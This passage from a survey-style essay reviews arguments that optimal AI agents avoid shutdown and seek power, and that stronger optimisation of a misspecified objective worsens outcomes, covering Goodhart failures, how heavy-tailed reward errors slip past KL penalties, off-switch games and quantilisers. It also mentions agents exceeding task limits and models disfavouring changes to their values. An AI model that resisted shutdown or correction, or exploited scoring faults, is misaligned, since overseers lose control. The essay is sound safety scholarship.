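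Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a more general mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The philosopher David Thorstad explains their model in detail before criticising it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy is one that earns the highest discounted total. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

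$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here *R* is a reward function the agent might have, and *V\** is the most it could earn under that function starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R(s)*, the reward for the present state, because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. 𝔼 averages over the possible reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions.

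To say what holds for "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues count the ways of rearranging rewards among outcomes. If the four outcomes in the decision tree are given the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, there are 24 possible arrangements, and in 18 of them the highest value goes to one of the three outcomes on the right. For their whole class of models, they prove that if the possible futures from one state include a relabelled copy of those from another, at least as many rearrangements give the first state more power than the second as give it less. They also prove that, by the same kind of count, moving towards the larger set of futures is at least as likely to be optimal, provided the agent can't reach either set by some other action.

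Shutdown in these models is usually a state that leads only to itself, so it offers the fewest possible futures. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents will tend to avoid it, and would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that their paper offers little argument for this conjecture.

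The theorems assume an agent that always finds the best policy, which is unrealistic for today's systems but less so for a superintelligent one. The assumptions about goals are harder to accept, because the agent has to care about a discounted sum of rewards for individual states, and the model leaves out training. The count of rearrangements describes the range of possible agents, and engineers may build agents from only a small part of that range.

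### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops some of these assumptions. He uses decision trees that can include chance events and lets the agent value the final outcomes in any way. He still assumes the agent maximises expected utility, although he doubts the argument that inconsistent agents would lose out by being exploited.

His "random agent" has goals drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and rules out no pattern of values except indifference to everything. He understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Since one range can be wider than another in several senses, he gives four definitions and works out how strongly a random agent would favour power under each.

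| Definition | Position X gives more power than position Y if | A random agent choosing between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | is more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | chooses X with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | X passes the inclusion test once we swap the names of some outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X |
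| Permuted interiority | X passes the interiority test once we swap the names of some outcomes | is more likely to choose X |

Under inclusion, one option offers everything another does and more, so it is never worse, but only some agents prefer it. A rail pass for the north and south of a country is better than a northern pass for a traveller who wants to go south, while a traveller who only wants to go north doesn't care which one she has. Under interiority, every agent with any preferences wants the larger option, because whatever lottery it would have had under the smaller one, it can now move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

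The permuted definitions compare positions that lead to different outcomes, such as a pass for the north and a pass for both the south and the east. The result for permuted inclusion is weak because extra options may be useless. Suppose one position gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes A, B and C, while a second offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second has more power under this definition. But an agent will take the first if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A, so the two positions are equally likely to be chosen.

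From these definitions, Tarsney can derive several of the instrumental goals Bostrom lists. An agent that survives could usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed, so survival gives it at least the same options. Free information does too, because the agent can always ignore it. The case for resources is weaker, because the claim that they help with every goal is an idealisation.

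Real choices nearly always close off some options while opening others, and in those cases the definitions often give no ranking. Tarsney proves that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent remove any one of them and gives the other three a chance of 1/3 each. A second position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that thinks one outcome is terrible (worth 0) and the others are all fine (worth 1) expects a value of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that thinks one outcome is wonderful (worth 1) and the others are worthless expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position a random agent is likely to choose depends on which kind of agent is more common, so no ranking by power can determine it in advance.

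An agent's choices are easier to predict when it is close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No maximiser can do better than that, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, so an agent with a real chance of it might accept a large sacrifice or risk to get it, unless it already expected to do well without it. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, in which even the most powerful people are far from absolute power, and seeking it is risky and rules out a quiet life. We could predict much less from his results about an agent in that position, even a highly intelligent one.

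One agent's power needn't reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so meek that each would give way if another suggested something else. Each of them therefore has complete control over the pizza. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way, which is the case people worry about when an agent has a misdirected objective.

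### Gallow on the cost of getting it

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. The decision tree left out factors like the time needed and the chance of failure.

We can add one. Suppose that an agent that goes right reaches the choice of three outcomes only with probability 1 − *r*, and otherwise ends up with the worst thing possible, worth 0. Suppose also that the values of the four ordinary outcomes are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that it goes right is then

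$$(1-r)\,\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

If the chance of failure is 50%, most random agents would rather shut down, however many outcomes there are. With three outcomes, 37.5% of them would rather not.

Some people answer Gallow that the costs would be lower for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so their answer assumes something about its desires. He is right about costs such as boredom or guilt, but the chance of failure also depends on skill. A better planner has a smaller *r*, and as *r* approaches 0, the probability rises back toward 3/4. This seems to be the best answer to his objection, and it applies most strongly to a superintelligent agent.

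Gallow also tests the thesis directly, with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random. He proves that in any one-off decision she is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. If all we know is that Sia can either seize a power station or leave it alone, she is equally likely to prefer either, because for any set of desires that favours seizing it, an equally probable opposite set favours leaving it alone.

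He does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, because a gamble's value is an average over many outcomes, so it is seldom the highest available. She is more likely to choose acts that give her more choices later, for the same reason that the agent in the decision tree goes right. And in many cases she is more likely to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to choose the first prize. There are three possible results, because getting the first prize with her old desires counts as different from getting it with her new ones. Two of the three require her to keep her desires, so in this simple case she keeps them two times out of three.

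None of this amounts to a bias towards survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so a Sia with randomly chosen desires is likely to play. Gallow also doubts that getting rid of people would give her more choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us.

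Gallow argues that it doesn't help to define power as the ability to get what you want without giving anything up. Free power is then valuable by definition, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will collect birthday candles. Tarsney has a good reply. Under the interiority definition, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept some small risk to gain power, so the result isn't limited to power that comes free. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow's results therefore count heavily against the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but less heavily against the claim that it is a serious risk.

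### Sharadin on how much is enough

Even an agent that wants resources might not want many of them. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. For example, Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, whatever his goals are, if the alternative is cooking and eating poison. This is much less alarming than it would be without the comparison, because Brett will probably never have to choose between the two.

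Sharadin applies this to a superintelligent agent. Taking extreme amounts of resources, rather than none, would help with almost any goal. But the agent will rarely face that choice, and we could prevent it by giving the agent a moderate amount. A reason to take extreme amounts rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but Sharadin denies that most goals provide one. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

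Bostrom replies to this in a footnote about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can never be completely sure that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. It could use more resources to count them again, test them, and then test the tests. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent maximises expected utility and has no better use for the resources, it keeps checking.

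This argument works only if the agent gives up nothing it values by checking, as Bostrom himself says. The thousandth recount might raise the probability of success by one part in a billion, and even a slight wish to leave people alone would outweigh that. An agent content with being 99.9% sure would have stopped long before. The footnote shows that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, but its example requires a strict maximiser with almost no other concerns.

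Another reply is to look at the goals developers are likely to choose. Companies may want agents to increase profits or cure diseases, and there is no obvious point at which more resources would stop helping with either. Sharadin considers a more general version of this reply, that most of the goals a superintelligence might have need extreme resources, and answers that nobody has given a reason to believe it. He adds that the reply gives up what made Bostrom's argument remarkable, that it needed no premise about the agent's goals. That is true, but an argument with such a premise could still be good.

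### Thorstad on the step to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that writers often treat as one. Goal realisation is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

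A defender can answer that Thorstad has these scruples because he is human, and that an agent that cared only about digits of pi would have none. But this shows only that such an agent is possible. To establish the third claim, the defender must also show that the agents we build are likely to be like that.

Thorstad doesn't think the theorems of Turner and colleagues can do this. They are about avoiding shutdown, and an agent that wants to save the whales also has a reason to avoid it, since it can't save any whales afterwards. This is a fair point about what the theorems prove, but shutdown is one of the main things people would try if a system turned out to have a misdirected objective. A general tendency to resist shutdown would make every other mistake harder to correct, even if the agent had no wish for power over anyone.

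He also shows that counting states can easily mislead. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If the left branch of the decision tree leads to nine dreams instead of one shutdown, and the right branch still leads to the same three outcomes, a random agent goes right with probability 3/12, or 1/4. Either telling agents about Dreamland would make most of them harmless, or a sensible agent would regard all the dreams as much the same, in which case counting states was a poor guide from the start.

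A defender would do better to accept that counting is a poor guide and ask what the agent's goal is about. An agent that wants to run a real factory gets none in any of the nine dreams, so adding more dreams gives it no reason to choose them. The prediction then holds for agents with goals in the outside world, but this defense again assumes something about their goals.

Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about what it will do. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. It doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be one, because his values weren't arranged at random. A superintelligent agent that had learned about morality from reasonably good training data might be no more likely than he is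 to have randomly arranged values. In terms of the decision tree, he thinks *q* is high. A defender can reply that *q* would have to be very high, because training that fails one time in a hundred may be good enough for most products but not for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

The dispute therefore depends on what training produces, and Thorstad gives some evidence on this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he admits was far from the best available, and it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, so a model planning a paperclip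 factory would never suggest using people as raw material. He adds that a machine with a single overriding goal could never work through all the possible obstacles to it, from termites to meteorites.

The point about obstacles is weak, since an agent doesn't need a complete list to notice that someone is about to switch it off. The point about human values is better, and it gives a reason to think the goals of such systems will be far from random. But GPT-4o's answer is evidence of what it understands and how it talks. A system can know that people would object to a plan and still carry it out if its training has rewarded finishing the task. Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have anything like random goals, and he allows that their values may make them uninterested in power.

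## How stronger pursuit of a mistaken objective makes its effects worse

Training might give a superintelligent agent an objective that is only slightly wrong. Most human instructions contain slight errors too, but several researchers have argued that the harm from such errors grows with the skill of the person or agent carrying out the instruction.

### From Wiener to Russell

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He reported that a learning machine that played draughts could beat the person who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He thought a machine could do plenty of damage just by being faster than people, even if it wasn't cleverer. For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt, surrounded by bottles nobody would buy, before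 learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the machines at any time, but he didn't know that he needed to. Wiener compared this kind of problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient falls over for lack of information about where his limbs are.

Wiener also imagined a machine that learned to fight a push-button war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules in a way that destroyed the country.

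Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast for us to step in, and we can't undo what it does, we should make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A mistaken purpose matters less when someone can see its effects and stop the machine in time, but he doubted that we could rely on this forever. We want machines to be both intelligent and obedient, as slaveholders wanted their slaves to be, and he thought that a machine couldn't be completely intelligent and completely obedient at once.

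Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) observed that when an objective depends on only some features of the world, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values. If we care about one of those others, we may hate the result. *Human Compatible* (2019) proposed an alternative to what Russell calls the standard model, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. *If We Succeed* (2022) argued that a highly competent machine, combined with people who can't state their preferences completely and correctly, is enough for a catastrophe, even if the machine isn't conscious and doesn't invent goals of its own. A slide from a 2021 course at UC Berkeley summarises this as "Smarter AI => worse outcome".

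Stronger pursuit of a mistaken objective doesn't always make its effects worse, and Russell's 2014 version of the claim says only "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that the claim is plausible when a system pushes a quantity to an unusual level, but less obviously true when the system only has to keep it at an ordinary one. As the title suggests, keeping a quantity as steady as possible can also be dangerous. Working through some small examples helps show when the claim holds.

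### A value left out of the objective

Imagine a water company with £10 million to divide between pumping and purification. If it spends £*a* million on pumping and £*b* million on purification, the value to its customers is

$$\ln a + \ln b, \qquad a + b \le 10.$$

Because of the logarithms, each extra pound does less good than the one before, and value falls without limit as either budget approaches zero. The company lets an AI system set the budget, but the system's objective includes only *a*, perhaps because it is easy to measure how much water comes out of the taps.

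| Pumping (*a*), which is also the system's score | Purification (*b*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the starting point) | 5 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At the start, £2 million is unspent. A system that pursues its objective mildly spends this money on pumping, and customers gain. After that, every extra pound for pumping has to come from the purification budget. Customers remain better off than at the start until *a* reaches about 8.16, and then their losses accelerate. The last step in the table raises the system's score by less than 1% and lowers the true value to customers by 2.29. A manager who checked the early results would have seen the score and the true value rise together, and could reasonably have concluded that the objective was good.

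*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person values, where limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. The paper proves that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute its objective includes, and get a higher score.

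This doesn't establish that the outcome is bad, because the lowest possible level might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which it is bad. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, as in the water example, or rising costs can produce these conditions. Optimising any fixed, incomplete objective will then eventually push true value below any given level, provided that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Choosing the mentioned attributes more carefully doesn't help if the objective still omits one that can fall that far.

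Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. None of them can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Users would lose about 30% of the possible value, which is bad but not catastrophic. The water example is different because customers can't do without purification.

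The model also suggests ways to prevent the collapse. One is to stop the agent from changing anything its objective leaves out, so that every gain in its score is a real gain. With *b* fixed at 5, the water system can raise *a* only to 5, which is the best budget. But an engineer would have to stop the system from affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.

People could instead revise the objective as circumstances change. A manager who saw the budget reach *a* = 5 and *b* = 5 could stop the system there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can guarantee improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In their model, the safest choice is to switch the agent off immediately if it might make a tiny gain by destroying a great deal of something its objective leaves out. Regular revision also requires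 an agent that lets people change its objective, and most goals give an agent some reason to resist that.

### Errors in the score

An objective can also cover everything that matters but measure it badly. People often describe this problem with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) quotes Marilyn Strathern's wording of the law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

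How much damage a bad measure does depends on the kind of error. Suppose a system compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score. Each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and both vary independently around zero in the familiar bell-shaped curve, with a variance of 1. Half the variation in scores then comes from error, so a plan's expected true value is half its score:

$$E[V \mid S] = \tfrac{1}{2}S.$$

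The best of 10 plans has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. The average true value rises to about 1.8 for the best of 100 and about 2.7 for the best of 10,000. The chosen plan's score is always too high on average, but a wider search still finds a better plan, so greater competence does no harm here.

Now suppose the score is exactly right for 999 plans in every 1,000. The remaining plan exploits a scoring fault that adds a random bonus of between 100 and a million points.

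| Plans compared | True value of the winner, with ordinary errors | True value of the winner, with rare but huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 10 or 100 plans, the faulty scoring works better than the noisy one because it is nearly always exact. But among 10,000 plans, about ten will get a bonus from the fault, and the one with the biggest bonus will score highest. On average, that plan is no better than one picked at random. The faulty scoring would therefore look better in small tests but fail under a powerful search.

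This is a crude version of what statisticians call a heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, demanding higher and higher scores eventually brings the expected true value back to the average. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising. They call the heavy-tailed failure "catastrophic Goodhart", although the expected result is only as bad as with no optimisation. It is catastrophic in the ordinary sense only if the plans that exploit the fault also do harm, or if an average plan was already dangerous.

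Kwa and colleagues were studying a safeguard that developers use when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's ratings and then scores the language model's answers. The developers penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and measure the distance with a quantity called KL divergence. Suppose the model behaves normally, except that with probability *c*/*t* it gives an answer that scores above *t*. Its average score then rises by roughly *c* or more, and the divergence is about

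$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{F(t)},$$

where *F*(*t*) is the original model's chance of scoring above *t*. Take *c* = 10 and *t* = 1,000,000, so that the model gives one such answer in 100,000. If *F*(*t*) is 1/*t*³, which is heavy-tailed, the divergence is only about 0.0003. If *F*(*t*) is *e*^(−*t*), which is light-tailed, the divergence is about 10. The safeguard therefore catches the second model and barely registers the first.

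To find out which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 30,000 random sequences of text and 16,000 sequences generated by a language model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one model's results on the random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high scores, but these were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of more than 13, while raising the average score by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring about two fairly small reward models, but nobody can search every possible sequence, and a much more capable system would search better than the researchers did.

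Even when errors have light tails, selecting for higher scores can stop helping if the errors depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only middling options, with true values between −1 and 1, have any error, and that error has a large variance. Almost all the very high scores then belong to middling options, so raising the required score eventually stops helping. They suspect that a similar dependence explains why other researchers have found that language models perform worse when trained too hard against a reward model.

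In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of failure that Goodhart's law covers. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the option with the highest score favours lucky errors as well as what the score is meant to measure. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds under ordinary conditions breaks down at the extremes, as it did when the water company's pumping budget reached 9.9. In causal Goodhart, an action changes the measure without changing what it measures, as when someone warms a thermometer to heat a room. In adversarial Goodhart, someone else games the measure for their own purposes.

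### Skill compared with blundering

A skilled agent with the wrong objective can do more or less harm than a clumsy one with the same objective, depending on how the clumsy one fails. In the water example, if a clumsy system spends the whole budget but splits it at random, the average value to customers is 2.61, slightly below their starting point of 2.71 and far above the −2.30 they get from the skilled system. But if it loses most of the money through bad contracts and leaves only £0.1 million for each purpose, the value falls to −4.61, which is worse than anything in the table.

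A competent agent with a mistaken objective is sometimes, but not always, more dangerous than an incompetent one. Competence makes the effects worse when the agent raises its score by using up something the objective leaves out, or when a wider search finds errors in the scoring. The harm then depends on how far the neglected thing can fall and whether anyone can intervene before it does. Competence does little harm, and may do good, if the neglected values tend to rise with the score, if the scoring errors are small and independent of true value, or if the agent meets its goal before the trade-offs begin. Competence also prevents accidents that neither people nor the agent want.

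A superintelligent agent would be more likely than a weaker one to reach the dangerous part of the curve. It would use up idle resources sooner, so the period in which everybody gains might be short, and it would consider plans that no tester had thought of. It could also act too quickly for the people watching it, which was Wiener's concern. These conclusions come from simple models, however, which don't show how often a real objective leaves out something as important as clean water.

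### Whether it would know what we meant

Wiener took several of his examples from stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation after machinery kills his son. A system that outperformed people in virtually all domains would surely know that he didn't want the money that way. One can reasonably ask why it would make a mistake that a child could spot.

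Thorstad makes a version of this objection. He accepts that objectives could be badly wrong if programmers had to write them as simple formulas, but doubts that a superintelligent system would need to be given its goals that way. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly stated goal. Thorstad also expects wide experience to make errors in learning rarer. Researchers once trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. A system trained on text about nearly everything people know could explain why that is a mistake.

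The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want without being motivated to provide it, as in the flood example. If the water system's objective counts only pumping, the system will use its knowledge that customers want clean water to predict when they will complain, and perhaps to delay the complaints until it has moved the money.

The objection succeeds against Wiener's literal-minded genie. Developers now give systems instructions in ordinary language and train them to do what people mean, so how a system understands an instruction can help determine what it tries to do. But developers also train systems on scores, which are only proxies for what people intend. A system that understands both the intention and the scoring can tell where they differ, and whether it follows the intention depends on what its training has rewarded. In some recent incidents, agents noted a limit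 on their task and exceeded it anyway, so understanding an instruction is evidently not always enough to make a system follow it.

Thorstad also argues that the degree of misdirection matters. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would have a misdirected objective, but nobody should fear it. He says we should expect a disaster only if we have reason to think the system would give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed everything we value.

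The water example gives this some support. Suppose the system's objective is ln *a* + 0.1 ln *b*, which gives purification only a tenth of its proper weight. However hard the system pursues this objective, it will stop at about *a* = 9.1 and *b* = 0.9, where true value is 2.11. Customers are worse off than at the start, but true value does not collapse. If purification gets a quarter of its proper weight, customers end up slightly better off than at the start.

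The form of the concern matters as well as its weight. Suppose the objective is *a* + 0.9*b*, so the system appears to care about purification almost as much as pumping. Every pound it moves from purification to pumping still raises its score slightly, down to the last pound, so a perfect optimiser will spend nothing on purification. A weaker system might stop early because the remaining gains were too small for it to notice. A system that values what we value could therefore still do great harm if it doesn't value those things more as they become scarce.

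### Proposed remedies

Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about its objective. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) sets out his three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

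The off-switch game, introduced by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows why uncertainty might help. A robot can carry out a plan immediately, do nothing, or ask a person, who either allows the plan or switches the robot off. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the person would value the plan at 6 and a 40% chance that they would value it at −4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, asking is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, because the person will block the plan if it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even without a rule requiring it to.

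People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, asking is worth 3.6 − 5.2*e*, and the robot will ask only if *e* is below about 31%. If the robot learns more about the person and becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, it will ask only if the person errs less than about 3.4% of the time. At 99%, the limit is about 0.7%. The more confident the robot is that it understands us, the less reason it has to let us overrule it. That may be harmless if the robot is right, but a robot that is confident and wrong will also act without asking. A superintelligent agent would probably learn about people quickly, so this protection could weaken when it is most needed.

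Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result using models that learn a person's preferences from their choices. If the person is fully rational, the robot always stays under supervision. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants. A standard neural network doesn't do this, because it produces a single best guess. They also describe a result by Thornley that a robot discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer that its shutdown button be pressed or that it stay unpressed, and will try to bring about the outcome it prefers, even by preventing people from pressing the button. The remedy also assumes that developers can make satisfying human preferences the machine's real goal, and faulty learning could prevent that too.

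A simpler idea is to make the agent satisfice, which means accepting any option that is good enough. The water company could tell its system to spend at least £5 million on pumping, but this wouldn't rule out spending £9.99 million. If the system picks at random from all the affordable budgets that meet the target, customers get an average value of about 2.0. With a target of £9.9 million, the average falls to about −1.5. Satisficing therefore helps only when the target is modest, and someone has to know what counts as modest. Kwa and colleagues point out that their analysis of high scores could also describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. With heavy-tailed errors, such an agent would gain nothing from a very demanding target.

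A satisficer might also create a maximiser, because building one is an acceptable option if it meets the target. Bounding the scores themselves has a different drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading system whose designers cap its rewards, which leaves it with no incentive to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in 2016 to limit how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. A quantiliser starts with a range of actions that people might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. In the earlier scoring system, where one plan in 1,000 exploits a fault, a quantiliser with *q* = 1% chooses among the ten highest-scoring plans in each thousand. One of these exploits the fault and the other nine really are excellent. The expected true value of its choice is about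 2.4, while a system that searches 10,000 plans for the highest score gets nothing.

A quantiliser also limits harm, because it can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original range. With *q* = 1%, the expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be if the agent chose at random from that range. The risk can still be large, though. In the example, the chance of picking a plan that exploits the fault rises from 0.1% to 10%, which would be intolerable if such a plan could kill people. With *q* = 0.1%, the quantiliser would always choose such a plan.

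The limit is also weaker for a series of decisions. If the agent quantilises each decision separately, a disaster that needs three particular choices could become 100³, or a million, times as likely. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but the developers then need a range of plans in which disasters are already extremely rare. People's ordinary behaviour might provide one for ordinary tasks. For a task no one has ever managed, such as curing a disease with no known cure, successful plans may be so rare in that range that the agent would need a tiny *q* to find one, and a tiny *q* gives very little protection.

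## Experiments on whether more capable models choose more consistently

Money pumps and quantilisers are ideas about imaginary agents, but researchers can test whether more capable language models make more consistent choices, because these models come in many sizes and can be asked the same question thousands of times. Here, saying that a model "prefers" one thing to another means only that it tends to choose it.

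### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and their answers varied, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and repeated it, usually ten times.

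They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$\Phi(z), \qquad \text{where } z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}.$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. The researchers fit the averages and variances to the recorded choices, then test them on choices they held back. If a model tended to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of averages and variances would predict its choices well.

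The predictions became more accurate as the models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse, also became rarer. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%.

One experiment tested whether models value situations for the endings they lead to. It used 20 small scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. If the good ending is worth 1, the bad one is worth 0, and the two starting situations have a 70% and a 20% chance of leading to the good ending, they should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted absurd probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, so the models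 seem to have valued the starting situations for what they would normally lead to.

Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models gave lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI had coercive power, which is reassuring, but also to changes to their own values. Bostrom's argument about keeping final goals predicts the second result, though ranking a change low in a questionnaire is very different from resisting it, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge.

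Newer models also choose consistently. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (*AI Revealed Preferences*, 2026) tested 20 models, up to OpenAI's GPT 5.4, on choices between tasks, and again found fewer cycles in the more capable ones. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven recent models, and these functions predicted on average 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. None of these studies includes the most capable models of autumn 2026.

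The trend therefore looks real, but avoiding cycles is a weak test. A system that always chose the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle. Many of the pairs are also easy, and even a model with rudimentary values would rank a kayak above an asteroid strike. More capable models are better at reading questions and following instructions, which would make their answers more consistent even if they had no goals.

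### Order, wording and rival rankings

A model's answer can depend on which option comes first. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In support of this, they show that averaging the two orders and treating such cases as ties makes utility functions fit better. They also found that this order effect was rarer in larger models.

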